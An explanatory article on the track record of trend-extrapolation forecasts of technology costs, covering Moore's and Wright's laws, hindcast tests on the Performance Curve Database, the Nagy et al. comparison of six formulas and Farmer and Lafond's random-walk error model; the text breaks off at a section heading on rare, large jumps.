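# How accurate technology trend forecasts without a causal mechanism have been, and whether that accuracy carries over to AI

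## What a forecast without a mechanism is, and how it is tested on the past

Technology forecasting estimates how cheap, capable or widely used a technology will become. A mechanism-free forecast does this by extending a past statistical pattern without modelling what causes it. For example, a forecaster can estimate what solar panels will cost in ten years by plotting their price over the past thirty years and extending the line. An engineer could instead build an estimate from the parts of a panel, the price of silicon and the efficiency that physics allows.

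A trend with an unknown cause may stop for an unknown reason. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of forecasting methods, says that extrapolation can work well in some situations but gets harder once the forces behind the trend change substantially. A forecaster who has only the trend line cannot easily tell whether those forces have changed.

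The usual defence of such forecasts is that overall progress can be steadier than the individual inventions behind it. In an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea, *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*, the Oxford complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer recalled a chip designer whose colleagues repeatedly had no idea where the next improvement would come from. Each time, somebody found one. Farmer said nobody had foreseen the particular inventions, yet performance reached roughly the level people had expected. This is an anecdote about one unusually successful industry. Since 2013, researchers around the University of Oxford and the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, have tried to measure the track record of such forecasts more widely. Their error rates are now also relevant to artificial intelligence, where forecasters extrapolate trends in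 a similar way.

### Two rules for drawing the line

Most of these tests use one of two rules. The first descends from Moore's law, the observation by the chip engineer Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Researchers have generalized it to say that a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, at a rate of its own:

cost after t years = p₀ · e^(µt)

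Here p₀ is the cost at the start, e is the constant 2.718 (rounded), and µ is the drift, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. The drift is negative when the cost is falling. If µ = −0.105, the cost each year is e^(−0.105), or about 0.90, times the cost the year before. A component that costs $100 today would cost $90 next year, $81 the year after and about $35 in ten years.

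On ordinary graph paper those prices make a curve that flattens over time, because 10% of a lower price is fewer dollars. The price drops by $10 in the first year and by less than $4 in the tenth. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal distances, so the step from $100 to $50 is as long as the step from $50 to $25, and a 10% fall is the same distance wherever it starts. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln(cost) = ln(p₀) + µt, a straight line with slope µ. A straight line on a logarithmic plot therefore means a constant percentage change, and a steeper line means a larger percentage.

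The percentages differ widely between technologies. *How predictable is technological progress* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimated a drift of −0.50 for transistors, which is a fall of about 39% a year, compared with −0.10 for solar modules and −0.02 for American milk.

The second rule is Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, and it replaces the calendar with a count of everything produced so far:

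cost = B · x^(−w)

In this formula x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Theodore Wright, an aviation businessman, reported in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about 20% whenever a plant doubled its cumulative production, which corresponds to w = 0.32. Suppose a plant has built 1,000 aircraft and the latest cost $100,000. Under the rule, the 2,000th will cost $80,000, the 4,000th $64,000 and the 8,000th about $51,000. The predicted cost of the 8,000th is the same whether the plant takes three years or thirty to reach it. A graph of cost against x is a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic.

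Wright's law looks more like a causal theory than Moore's does, and people often read it as one. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes the common interpretation, "learning by doing", in which cumulative production is a proxy for effort and a firm or industry learns more as it makes more. But costs can fall as production rises for other reasons. Bigger factories bring economies of scale, and Farmer told Hear This Idea that the factors are hard to separate. Causation might also run the other way, with low prices attracting buyers and so raising production. The forecasting tests don't require knowing the cause, because researchers only fit w to past data, extend the relation, and check the result. A policymaker who wants to subsidise production to bring a price down does need the causal reading to be true, and a good forecasting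 record would not by itself establish that.

Forecasting cost with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which a rule based only on time does not need. Tests usually skip this step. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), for instance, assumes throughout that cumulative production is known in advance. Such tests are a fair check of the relation between production and cost, but they somewhat overstate how accurate Wright's law would be in practice.

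### Pretending to stand in the past

A hindcast is a way to test a forecasting method without waiting years for the outcome. The tester makes a forecast using only data up to some past date, then scores it against what happened afterwards.

Suppose an invented product's unit cost over ten years was $100, $88, $82, $72, $66, $59, $56, $55, $52 and $50. To test a forecast made at the end of year 6, the tester uses only the first six figures. The cost fell from $100 to $59 in five yearly steps, an average of 10% a year. Continuing at that rate from $59 gives forecasts of $53.1, $47.8, $43.0 and $38.7 for years 7 to 10.

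Now the tester uncovers the real figures. In year 10 the product cost $50, against a forecast of $38.7. The standard score is the log error, which Nagy and colleagues define as the logarithm of the actual value minus the logarithm of the forecast:

log error = ln(50) − ln(38.7) = 0.26

Raising e to the log error gives the ratio of the actual cost to the forecast cost, which is about 1.3 here. A cost that is double the forecast has a log error of +0.69, and one that is half the forecast has −0.69. These errors are equal in size and opposite in sign, whereas in percentages the first would be a 100% miss and the second a 50% miss.

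One start date yields four forecasts. The tester then moves forward a year, drops the oldest figure, refits the line to years 2 to 7 and forecasts years 8 to 10, and carries on until the data run out. The successive forecasts for year 10 look like this:

| Standing in year | Years fitted | Fitted yearly fall | Forecast for year 10 | Log error | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1–6 | 10.0% | $38.7 | 0.26 | 1.29 |
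| 7 | 2–7 | 8.6% | $42.7 | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 3–8 | 7.7% | $46.9 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 4–9 | 6.3% | $48.7 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

Including the shorter forecasts, the series gives ten hindcasts. The procedure is essentially that of Farmer and Lafond, who also estimate each trend from five yearly changes and start each forecast from the latest known cost. They admit that five is very few, but chose it because a short window leaves more years to forecast. Nagy and colleagues instead fit a regression line to all the data before the start date and take the forecast from that line, even when the latest cost is above or below it.

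*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* points out that the hindcast errors for a single technology are not independent. All ten errors in the invented series are positive because the same slowdown in progress after year 6 affected every forecast. Farmer and Lafond's 53 series yield 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead, but these provide much less evidence than 6,391 separate technologies would.

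### Why a good fit is not enough

Measuring how closely a line fits all the data does not test how well it forecasts. In the invented series, a steady 10% decline matches every figure from years 1 to 6 to within about 2%, but four years later the cost was 29% above the line.

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a formula will forecast well, because the formula was fitted to the same points it is judged on. The more adjustable constants it has, the more closely it can match chance variations in those points, which do not repeat. Nagy and colleagues found this with a formula from the economist William Nordhaus that combines elapsed time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well but gave large and inconsistent out-of-sample errors (errors on data not used in the fitting), and they dropped it from their statistical comparison. For the same reason, error bars based on the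 scatter around a fitted line can be too narrow for the forecasts that follow, as happened in several studies cited by Farmer and Lafond.

Any formula, however simple, can also fail because the world changes after the period it was fitted to. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) cites research by Fox and colleagues on manufacturing forecasts that use early production lots to predict the labour hours of later ones. Even under the best conditions, errors reached about 25% in either direction. Johnstone says the main reason is that the learning curve often doesn't stay straight over a product's whole life. A hindcast detects both overfitting and bends in the curve because it tests the forecast against data that weren't used to fit it.

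### The data, and the assumption that replaces a mechanism

Hindcasting needs long, consistently measured records of many technologies. The main source is the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute from research articles, government reports, market research and other published figures. A typical series lists a product's inflation-adjusted unit cost or price and the quantity produced for each year. For the 2013 tests, Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of both figures without gaps, and a unit that kept the same function throughout. Sixty-two series qualified, the longest covering 39 years.

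For their own study, Farmer and Lafond removed near-duplicates and added a few other datasets, leaving 66 technologies. The odd mixture includes transistors, memory chips, solar modules, nuclear electricity, DNA sequencing, television sets, electric ranges, Japanese beer and refined cane sugar. About two-thirds of the series are chemicals and metals such as polystyrene and aluminium, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Many of the chemical series end around 1972 because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published that year. The compilers included whatever data they could find, which may bias the sample.

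Even a good series is short, often only 15 or 20 yearly figures, which is too few to show how often a trend of that kind breaks. Farmer and Lafond get around this by assuming that all technologies follow the same random process, each with its own drift and volatility. This assumption takes the place of the causal mechanism that another sort of forecast would use. Volatility, written K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift, or roughly how bumpy the path is.

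If that is right, we can use forecast errors for aluminium in the 1960s to learn about forecasts for solar panels in the 2030s, but we first have to put the errors on a common scale. Suppose forecasts for Japanese beer and for DRAM, a type of computer memory, both have a log error of 0.2. Beer has a volatility of 0.05, so its error is four times the size of a typical yearly fluctuation. DRAM has a volatility of 0.38, so the same error is only about half a typical fluctuation. Dividing each error by the technology's own volatility makes the errors comparable, so we can pool them across dozens of technologies.

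Pooling also partly accounts for the risk that a trend will stop. Several series in the collection contain clear breaks, and Farmer and Lafond left them in, so the pooled errors include the errors those breaks caused. They argue that breaks happen but "are not so large and so common" as to defeat forecasting. However, the pooled errors are a reliable guide only for technologies that behave like those in the pool. Forecasts for a new technology that breaks from its trend more often than chemicals and memory chips did would have larger errors than the pool suggests, and the technology's first few years of data might not reveal this difference.

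### From Wright to the systematic tests

The curves are much older than the tests. Analysts at RAND, the research organisation that advised the US Air Force, began checking Wright's relation soon after the Second World War. Alchian's study, *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (1963), was complete by 1949, but it relied on classified data and was not published until 1963. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, examined whether a straight line on log-log paper described aircraft costs accurately. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, found that the most economical number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year. Moore considered heat, manufacturing yield and space on the silicon, but got the forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 by extending the trend for ten years. According to the Computer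 History Museum's *1965*, the industry met the projection, after which Moore slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. In 1968 the Boston Consulting Group applied the experience curve to whole industries, whereas Wright had studied single factories.

Official forecasting mostly relied on expert judgment instead. The National Research Council dates the modern discipline to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report by a committee of experts for the US Army Air Forces. RAND later devised the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, then revise their answers over several rounds after seeing a summary of everyone's responses. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond still described expert opinion as the most widely used approach. They wanted to keep it alongside statistical methods but complained that its accuracy is very hard to assess. They also noted that, for several decades,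 forecasts of American nuclear power costs had been too low by a factor of about three.

Extrapolators also had little evidence of how reliable their forecasts were. In *Patterns of technological evolution*, lecture slides for a Santa Fe summer school, Farmer (2009) listed the uses of performance curves and then asked, "How reliable are projections?" Nagy and colleagues published the first large comparison four years later. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews the following decade of work at Oxford, most of it on statistical models of these cost curves. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach from what technologies cost to how widely people adopt them.

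## Six formulas compared on 62 technologies

To find out which proposed formula forecasts costs best, Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts with Moore's law, Wright's law and four others on the same 62 series. Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's, but the gap was small compared with the differences between technologies.

### What drives cost in each formula

Each formula gives the logarithm of a product's inflation-adjusted unit cost. In the table, t is the year, q is the quantity produced during that year, and x is cumulative production through the end of that year. The forecaster fits the constants a, b and c to past data.

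| Formula | log(unit cost) = | What cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | b + a·t | The date |
| Wright | b + a·log(x) | Everything produced so far |
| Lagged Wright | b + a·log(x − q) | Everything produced up to the end of last year |
| Goddard | b + a·log(q) | This year's output |
| Sinclair–Klepper–Cohen | b + a·log(q) + c·log(x − q) | This year's output and everything before it |
| Nordhaus | b + a·t + c·log(x) | The date and everything produced so far |

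In Moore's law, cost depends only on the date, not on anything people do. If that is really true, a government should not expect solar panels to get cheaper any sooner because it doubles its research budget or orders more of them.

Wright's law, read as learning by doing, assumes that producers never forget, because a panel made in 1980 counts as much as one made last month. The lagged version leaves out the current year's output, which would make sense if producers needed time to apply what they had learned.

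C. Goddard's 1982 formula is based on economies of scale instead. A factory making a million units a year can have lower unit costs than one making a thousand, regardless of how much either made in the past. The difference from Wright's law matters most when annual output drops. Under Wright's law, the predicted unit cost keeps falling, only more slowly, because cumulative production still grows. Under Goddard's formula, a 20% drop in annual output raises the predicted unit cost by about 7% if a is −0.32, the value from Wright's aeroplanes.

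The last two formulas each combine two variables. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined scale and past experience in a 2000 study of a large chemical producer, and Nordhaus combined experience and time.

### Making and scoring the forecasts

Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts for every possible pair of start and target years, fitting each formula by least squares to all the data before the start year.

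Long series supply far more of these pairs than short ones. If the first forecast needs five years of data, for example, a 10-year series gives 15 pairs and a 39-year series gives 595. The five formulas in the final comparison, which excluded Nordhaus's, produced 7,549 errors each, or 37,745 in total. A plain average of these errors would mostly reflect the few longest series. It would also mix forecasts one year ahead with forecasts decades ahead, and treat overlapping forecasts as independent.

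To get around this, Nagy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the errors themselves:

√|log error| = (α + u) + (β + v)·τ + noise

Here τ is the forecast horizon in years. Each formula has its own intercept α and slope β. A formula with a high α forecasts badly even at short range, and one with a high β gets worse quickly as the horizon lengthens. Each technology has its own adjustments u and v, which are negative for beer because it is easy to forecast. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because α and β are fixed numbers while u and v are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. The model also accounts for forecasts with neighbouring start and target years, which tend to have similar errors.

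Using random draws, the model needs only 16 parameters, whereas fitting a separate intercept and slope to every combination of technology and formula would take 620. But it assumes that a technology is equally hard to forecast with any formula. If Wright's law works better for aircraft and Moore's law works better for chips, the model can't account for that, and its tests may somewhat overstate statistical significance.

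The square root has no theoretical basis. Nagy and colleagues searched a family of transformations and chose the square root because it gave the best straight-line fit between the observed errors and the forecast horizon.

### What "2.5% per year" means

The paper's main result is that the square root of the log error grows by about 2.5% per year. This figure is the slope β, meaning that the square root of the log error rises by about 0.025 for each extra year of horizon. It doesn't mean that a forecast drifts another 2.5% from the true cost each year. Across the five formulas, β ranged from 0.024 to 0.028 and α from 0.16 to 0.19.

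With α at the middle of its range, 0.175, the expected root error ten years ahead is 0.175 + 10 × 0.025 = 0.425. Squaring this to undo the square root gives a log error of 0.18. Undoing the logarithm gives 10 to the power 0.18, so a typical ten-year forecast was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

| Years ahead | Root error | Log error (base 10) | Typical factor error | Using the lowest and highest α and β |
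|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 1.08–1.12 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.23 | 1.20–1.28 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.18 | 1.52 | 1.45–1.66 |
| 20 | 0.675 | 0.46 | 2.86 | 2.57–3.65 |

The last column pairs the lowest intercept with the lowest slope and the highest intercept with the highest slope, so it somewhat exaggerates the spread between real formulas.

The base of the logarithm makes a large difference. With natural logarithms, the same α and β would give a factor of only 1.6 at twenty years. The paper's formulas just have "log", but a note on one of its graphs equates an error of 10 to the power 0.5 with a forecast three times the actual value, which points to base 10. The paper's forecast for solar electricity also fits base 10. Its error range for 2020, eleven years after the data end, runs from half the central estimate to double it. With natural logarithms, the range would be that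 wide only if solar were about the hardest of the 62 technologies to forecast.

The model's noise is symmetric around the expected root error, so the factors in the table are roughly medians. For a technology of average difficulty, about half the forecasts were off by more than the factor shown.

Whether an error of a factor of 1.5 is good depends on how fast the cost was changing. If a product gets 10% cheaper every year, a forecast that its price will stay the same is too high by a factor of 2.9 after ten years, so an error of 1.5 is a clear improvement. If the product gets 2% cheaper every year, the no-change forecast is off by a factor of only 1.2, which leaves little for a formula to improve on. Nagy and colleagues did not include a no-change forecast in the comparison, so their results rank the formulas against each other but don't show how much any formula adds for the slow-moving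 products in the sample.

### The ranking

At the 5% significance level, Goddard's formula had a higher intercept than each of the other four, meaning larger errors at short horizons. The Sinclair–Klepper–Cohen formula had a steeper slope than Wright's law, lagged Wright and Goddard, so it did worse at long horizons. Moore's law had a steeper slope than Wright's law, but the difference was borderline significant.

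Five formulas make ten pairs, and comparing both the intercept and the slope for each pair makes twenty tests. Even if the formulas were equally good, one test in twenty would come out significant on average. Goddard's short-range errors stand out against all four alternatives, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but Wright's lead over Moore is much less certain. Wright's law also had an advantage because the hindcasts treated future production as known. Wright's and Moore's laws performed so similarly largely because production tended to grow at a steady percentage rate.

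Nagy and colleagues took Goddard's result as evidence that both learning and scale lower costs, since cumulative production seems to contain information that annual production lacks. They also thought that scale must matter a good deal, since Goddard's formula was not much worse than the others. I would not rely heavily on either inference, because annual output fluctuates with the business cycle while the cumulative total moves smoothly. If costs were falling steadily for some unrelated reason, Goddard's formula would still give worse short-range forecasts whenever a recession hit. A proper test needs technologies whose annual output fell substantially, and the database has few of them.

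Forecast error depended much more on the technology than on the formula. The adjustments for individual technologies ran from about −0.10 to +0.17 in the intercept and from −0.018 to +0.015 in the slope. Those ranges are eight or nine times as wide as the ranges across formulas, and Nagy and colleagues describe the resulting difference in forecast errors as about an order of magnitude. At ten years, the typical error is a factor of 1.2 for a technology halfway to the predictable end of both ranges and a factor of 2.2 for one halfway to the unpredictable end.

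Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast because their costs changed slowly. Farmer and Lafond estimate that all four got cheaper by about 3% a year or less.

A technology's adjustments are calculated from its own past forecast errors, so a forecaster can't know them in advance for a new technology. The best available assumption is that the new technology is a random draw from the same distribution as the 62 studied. All but one of the 62 fell inside the region that should contain 95% of them, but this supports the assumption only weakly, because the region was estimated from the same technologies.

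### Why a closer fit gave worse forecasts

Nordhaus's formula reduces to Moore's law when c is zero and to Wright's law when a is zero. A least-squares fit of the formula to past data is therefore always at least as close as a fit of either law alone. But its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

The trouble is that time and cumulative production usually rise together. Suppose that the logarithm of cumulative production has grown by 0.20 a year, and the logarithm of cost has fallen by 0.10 a year. In Nordhaus's formula the yearly change in log cost is a + 0.20c, and any pair of constants that makes this equal to −0.10 reproduces the past perfectly. The pairs disagree only when production growth changes. This is what four of them predict for a product that costs $100 today, if production growth slows to 0.10 a year:

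| a | c | Past yearly change in log cost | Predicted yearly change | Predicted cost in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 (Moore) | −0.10 | −0.10 | $37 |
| 0 (Wright) | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.05 | $61 |
| +0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0 | $100 |
| −0.30 | +1.0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | $14 |

Real production grows slightly unevenly, and least squares uses those irregularities to choose between the pairs. With only ten or fifteen yearly figures, the irregularities mostly reflect measurement error and luck rather than the causes of cost. One more year of data can move the fit from the $61 row to the $14 row. Moore's and Wright's laws each fix one constant at zero, which rules out most of the table in advance. That may not describe the world correctly, but it keeps the forecasts stable.

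The Sinclair–Klepper–Cohen formula has a milder version of the same problem, since a growing industry's annual output and its past total also rise together. Nagy and colleagues attribute its long-range errors to the extra constant. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* later made the more general point that fitting more than one parameter to a short series often makes out-of-sample forecasts worse. Its model therefore estimates a single slope for each technology.

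Costs may nevertheless fall with both time and experience, but series this short cannot separate the two effects. Nordhaus had already raised this difficulty in the paper the formula comes from.

### Forecasts that jump away from the latest price

The main technical criticism came from Farmer, who co-wrote the paper, and Lafond. They objected to fitting a line through the levels of cost and reading the forecast off that line, because the forecast can then start with a jump away from the latest cost.

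The invented product's cost fell from $100 to $52 over nine years. Fitting a line to the logarithms of all nine costs gives a forecast of $45 for year 10. That would be a 13% fall in one year, although the cost had fallen by less than 6% the year before. Applying the average yearly percentage fall to the latest cost gives $48, which is closer to the actual cost of $50.

A forecast that jumps from the latest cost back towards the trend line is sometimes right. The data for the solar forecast end in 2009, after higher material prices had pushed the cost of solar electricity above its long-term trend. The paper's one-year forecast drops sharply from the last observed cost towards the trend line, and Nagy and colleagues noted that industry experts also expected the rise to be short-lived. Forecasting from the trend line works well when the latest deviation is temporary, but badly when it is permanent.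 Over their whole sample, Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk, which starts from the latest cost and treats every past shock as permanent, was more accurate on average than the trend line, especially at short horizons.

This means that the short-range errors in the table of factor errors are larger than they had to be. An intercept of 0.175 corresponds to an error of about 7% even at a horizon of zero years, where a forecast that starts from the latest cost has no error. The same problem also casts some doubt on Goddard's last place at short range. Goddard may rank last because annual production is a poor guide to how costs change from year to year, or only because its fitted line tends to lie further from the latest cost. Hindcasts that all started from the latest cost would help to distinguish between these explanations.

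Nagy and colleagues knew about the alternative but did not use it, because they wanted to test the formulas as earlier writers had presented them and because they found that the errors were more stable with the method they chose. They said they aimed to compare existing formulas, not to build the best possible forecasting model. That is a fair defence of the ranking, since the same handicap applied to every formula, but a weaker defence of using the error sizes.

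Fitting levels can also produce a spurious relation, because two quantities that both drift steadily in one direction can look closely related even when nothing connects them. In about half the cases examined in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, a regression of cost levels on production levels showed a warning sign of this problem. The paper uses yearly changes instead, though by its own account its version of this method does not fully solve the problem.

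Farmer and Lafond also complained that pooling errors from different horizons had required ad hoc assumptions, such as that the square root of the error grows linearly with the horizon. A random walk model implies a specific rate of error growth, which researchers can test with a hindcast.

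## How large the errors are: 53 technologies treated as random walks

Farmer and Lafond wanted to estimate the likely size of a forecast's error when making the forecast. They could then produce a distributional forecast, which gives probabilities for a range of prices instead of predicting a single price. They derived a formula by changing one assumption about the yearly ups and downs in a technology's cost, then tested it with hindcasts on 53 technologies.

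### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Costs never fall by exactly the same percentage every year. The traditional way to allow for this is to add a random deviation to a straight line:

ln(cost in year t) = a + µt + eₜ

Suppose a fire at a supplier's factory pushes a component's price 20% above the line this year. In this model the deviation eₜ affects only this year's price, so next year's expected price is back on the line.

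Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

ln(cost in year t) = ln(cost in year t − 1) + µ + nₜ

Each year's cost now starts from the previous year's. After the fire, the price keeps falling at the usual rate, but from a level 20% higher. Later shocks may offset the rise by chance, but nothing in the model pulls the price back to the old line. The shocks nₜ follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the technology's volatility.

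A fixed trend line and a random walk give very different error ranges. A university teaching note, *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, simulates both for a series that rises by an average of 1 per step, with random shocks whose standard deviation is 2. If the forecaster knows the trend exactly, the 95% range around the fixed line is about ±3.9 at every horizon. The random walk's range widens with the square root of the horizon and reaches ±19.6 after 25 steps.

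In practice the forecaster has to estimate the trend, and a slightly wrong slope makes the errors of both models grow. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, worked out how much a forecaster loses by picking the wrong model. For 20 years of data, their approximate formulas give these ratios of the squared error to what the right model would have produced:

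| What the series really is | Model used | 1 year ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Fixed line | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Fixed line | Random walk | 1.7 | 2.5 |

So the random walk is the safer choice at short range, but not obviously at long range. The stronger argument for it is that it guards against false confidence. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks that grew by 2.5% per step and fitted a fixed line to 100 points of each. The usual formula put the standard error of the growth rate at 0.04 percentage points, about a twelfth of the true figure of 0.51. When they instead treated a fixed trend as a random walk, the usual formula overstated the uncertainty about tenfold.

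Most technology series are too short to identify the right model with a statistical test, so Farmer and Lafond relied on the random walk's better forecasting record.

### Two sources of error

To make a forecast, they take the latest cost and continue at the average rate of the last m yearly changes. That average, µ̂, is just the total change in log cost over the window divided by m, so only the first and last costs in the window affect it. The forecast for τ years ahead is

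ln(forecast cost) = ln(latest cost) + µ̂τ

According to the model, the actual cost will be

ln(actual cost) = ln(latest cost) + µτ + n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ

Subtracting the first from the second gives the log error:

log error = τ(µ − µ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

The first term is the error in the estimated drift. Suppose a technology's true drift is −0.10, but five lucky years give an estimate of −0.14. The forecast is too low by 0.04 after one year and by 0.40 after ten, when the technology costs about 1.5 times the forecast even without further shocks. The second term is the sum of the shocks between the forecast date and the target year, which nobody could have predicted.

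The variance of each term follows from the rules for independent random numbers. An average of m shocks has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. A sum of τ shocks has variance K²τ. The drift estimate depends only on shocks before the forecast date, while the sum contains only later ones, so the two terms are independent and their variances add:

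variance of the log error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Econometricians had already published the formula in 1991. Farmer and Lafond applied it to technologies and tested it.

The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the window of past data. With a five-year window, the drift part is twice as large as the shock part at ten years and four times as large at twenty. More history reduces only the drift part, so even a forecaster with unlimited data would face a variance of K²τ from the shocks.

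### Why the errors follow a Student distribution

If the forecaster knew K, dividing the log error by K√(τ + τ²/m) would give a number from the standard normal distribution for any technology and horizon. The forecaster could then pool the scaled errors from a one-year forecast for milk and a fifteen-year forecast for transistors.

But K also has to be estimated from the m changes in the window. Five changes will sometimes vary unusually little by chance, which makes the estimate of K too small and the ratio too large. The ratio therefore follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. For m = 5, the central 95% of the distribution runs from −2.8 to +2.8, compared with ±1.96 for the normal.

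The average squared error, in units of the estimated volatility, becomes

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The extra factor is 2 for a five-year window and 1.07 for a 33-year window. It is infinite at m = 3, so the hindcasts need at least four yearly changes.

The forecast is a median, so under the model the cost is equally likely to end up above or below it. The average outcome is higher because a cost can end up many times the forecast but cannot fall below zero. Farmer and Lafond preferred the median partly because calculating it doesn't require an estimate of K.

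### Good years that follow good years

The derivation assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each shock arrive a year late:

yearly change in log cost = µ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is a fresh shock and θ is the fraction that carries over into the following year. When θ is positive, a forecaster is more likely to mistake a good run for a fast trend, and later shocks are less likely to cancel out. The variance of the log error becomes

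K² × A*/(1 + θ²)

where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

Setting θ to zero recovers the simpler formula.

A single series is too short to give a useful estimate of θ, so they used one value for every technology and every date. They estimated it in two ways, which gave very different values. The first was to estimate θ for each technology from its full series and average the results. Eight technologies gave estimates near +1 or −1, a sign that the estimation had failed. Across the other 45, θ averaged 0.27, or 0.25 when weighted toward technologies with more forecasts.

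Averaging could account for a θ of around 0.25, and so for all the carry-over that the individual series show. Many of the series record the average cost over a year, and the economist Holbrook Working pointed out in 1960 that when a random walk is averaged over successive periods, the changes from one average to the next are correlated. If the cost moves continuously, the correlation is 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27.

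The other method was to find the θ that makes the predicted errors as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole set of technologies 3,000 times for each candidate value and compared the average squared errors at horizons of one to twenty years. They used the best match, θ = 0.63, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next. With θ at zero, the predicted squared errors are only about half the real ones.

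So θ = 0.63 partly measures autocorrelation and partly corrects for whatever else the model leaves out, such as changes in trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* includes the same kind of noise, and one reason it gives is the need to raise the theoretical errors to the observed level.

If the real errors had been much larger, though, the correction could not have matched them with any value of θ. For five-year windows and long horizons, the formula with θ = 0.63 raises the squared error by a factor of 1.7, and raising θ to 1 would only increase that factor to 1.8. Most of the gap that remains at θ = 0.63 arises because an estimate of K from five correlated changes tends to be too low.

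The table applies the formula to a technology with K = 0.07, the median of the 53, using a five-year window. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the forecast.

| Years ahead | Shock part (τ) | Drift part (τ²/5) | One-standard-deviation error, θ = 0 | One-standard-deviation error, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | factor of 1.08 | factor of 1.08 |
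| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.01 | 2.50 |

Knowing θ improves the error bars much more than the forecast. When Farmer and Lafond used the carry-over to adjust the forecasts themselves, the errors shrank by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

### The test

Of 66 technologies, Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. This excluded nuclear power and crude oil, among others. Using five-year windows, they could make 8,212 forecasts, but their main results use only the 6,391 that extend no more than twenty years ahead.

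Long series dominate both counts. A series of T years gives (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so the 79 years of American milk prices supply 2,701 of the 8,212. Within the twenty-year limit, milk still supplies 1,270 forecasts, one in five, and the six longest series supply more than half. Farmer and Lafond recalculated the errors with equal weight for each technology and found no qualitative change. They also repeated the analysis 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew with the horizon in the same way. Still, only nine technologies have enough data for a forecast at twenty years, the longest horizon, and the imbalance is worst there, with milk supplying 54 of the 121 forecasts.

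Standard significance tests also can't be used because the forecasts overlap, so Farmer and Lafond built replicas of the dataset. For each technology, they simulated a random walk with the same length, drift and volatility as the real series, then ran the same hindcasts on the simulated costs. They repeated this thousands of times to measure how far the results would stray from the theory by chance if the model were true. A real result outside the range of nearly all the replicas is evidence against the model.

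The simulated margins of error are probably too narrow, because the replicas generate each technology's shocks separately. Many of the real series are for chemicals from the same decades, and a change in the price of oil or natural gas would have affected many of them at once. Because the 53 histories are partly connected, they contain less information than 53 independent ones would.

### What the forecast errors looked like

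The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts. With θ = 0.63, the average squared error lay inside the simulated 95% range at all twenty horizons, although it was right at the edge at one year. With θ = 0, it was far outside the range. A θ of 0.25 fit the data poorly at horizons of one to six years and only marginally at longer ones.

Farmer and Lafond tuned θ to the average size of the errors, so the agreement in size is not independent evidence. How fast the errors grow with the forecast horizon is better evidence, because a single constant had to fit twenty horizons at once. Farmer and Lafond had thought it quite plausible that errors would grow faster than a random walk allows, which would happen if the effects of old shocks faded extremely slowly or if drifts kept changing. They saw no strong sign of either.

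At a horizon of twenty years, four-fifths of the squared error predicted by the simple formula comes from estimating the drift from only five changes in a five-year window. The agreement at long range is therefore mostly evidence that a slope estimated from so few noisy changes is unreliable, and weaker evidence about how shocks accumulate over two decades.

The pooled errors also roughly followed the predicted Student's t distribution. Farmer and Lafond measured the gap in three ways. With θ = 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the replicas were further from the theoretical curve than the real data were, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With θ = 0.25, about 1% or less of the replicas were further away.

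#### Rare, large jumps

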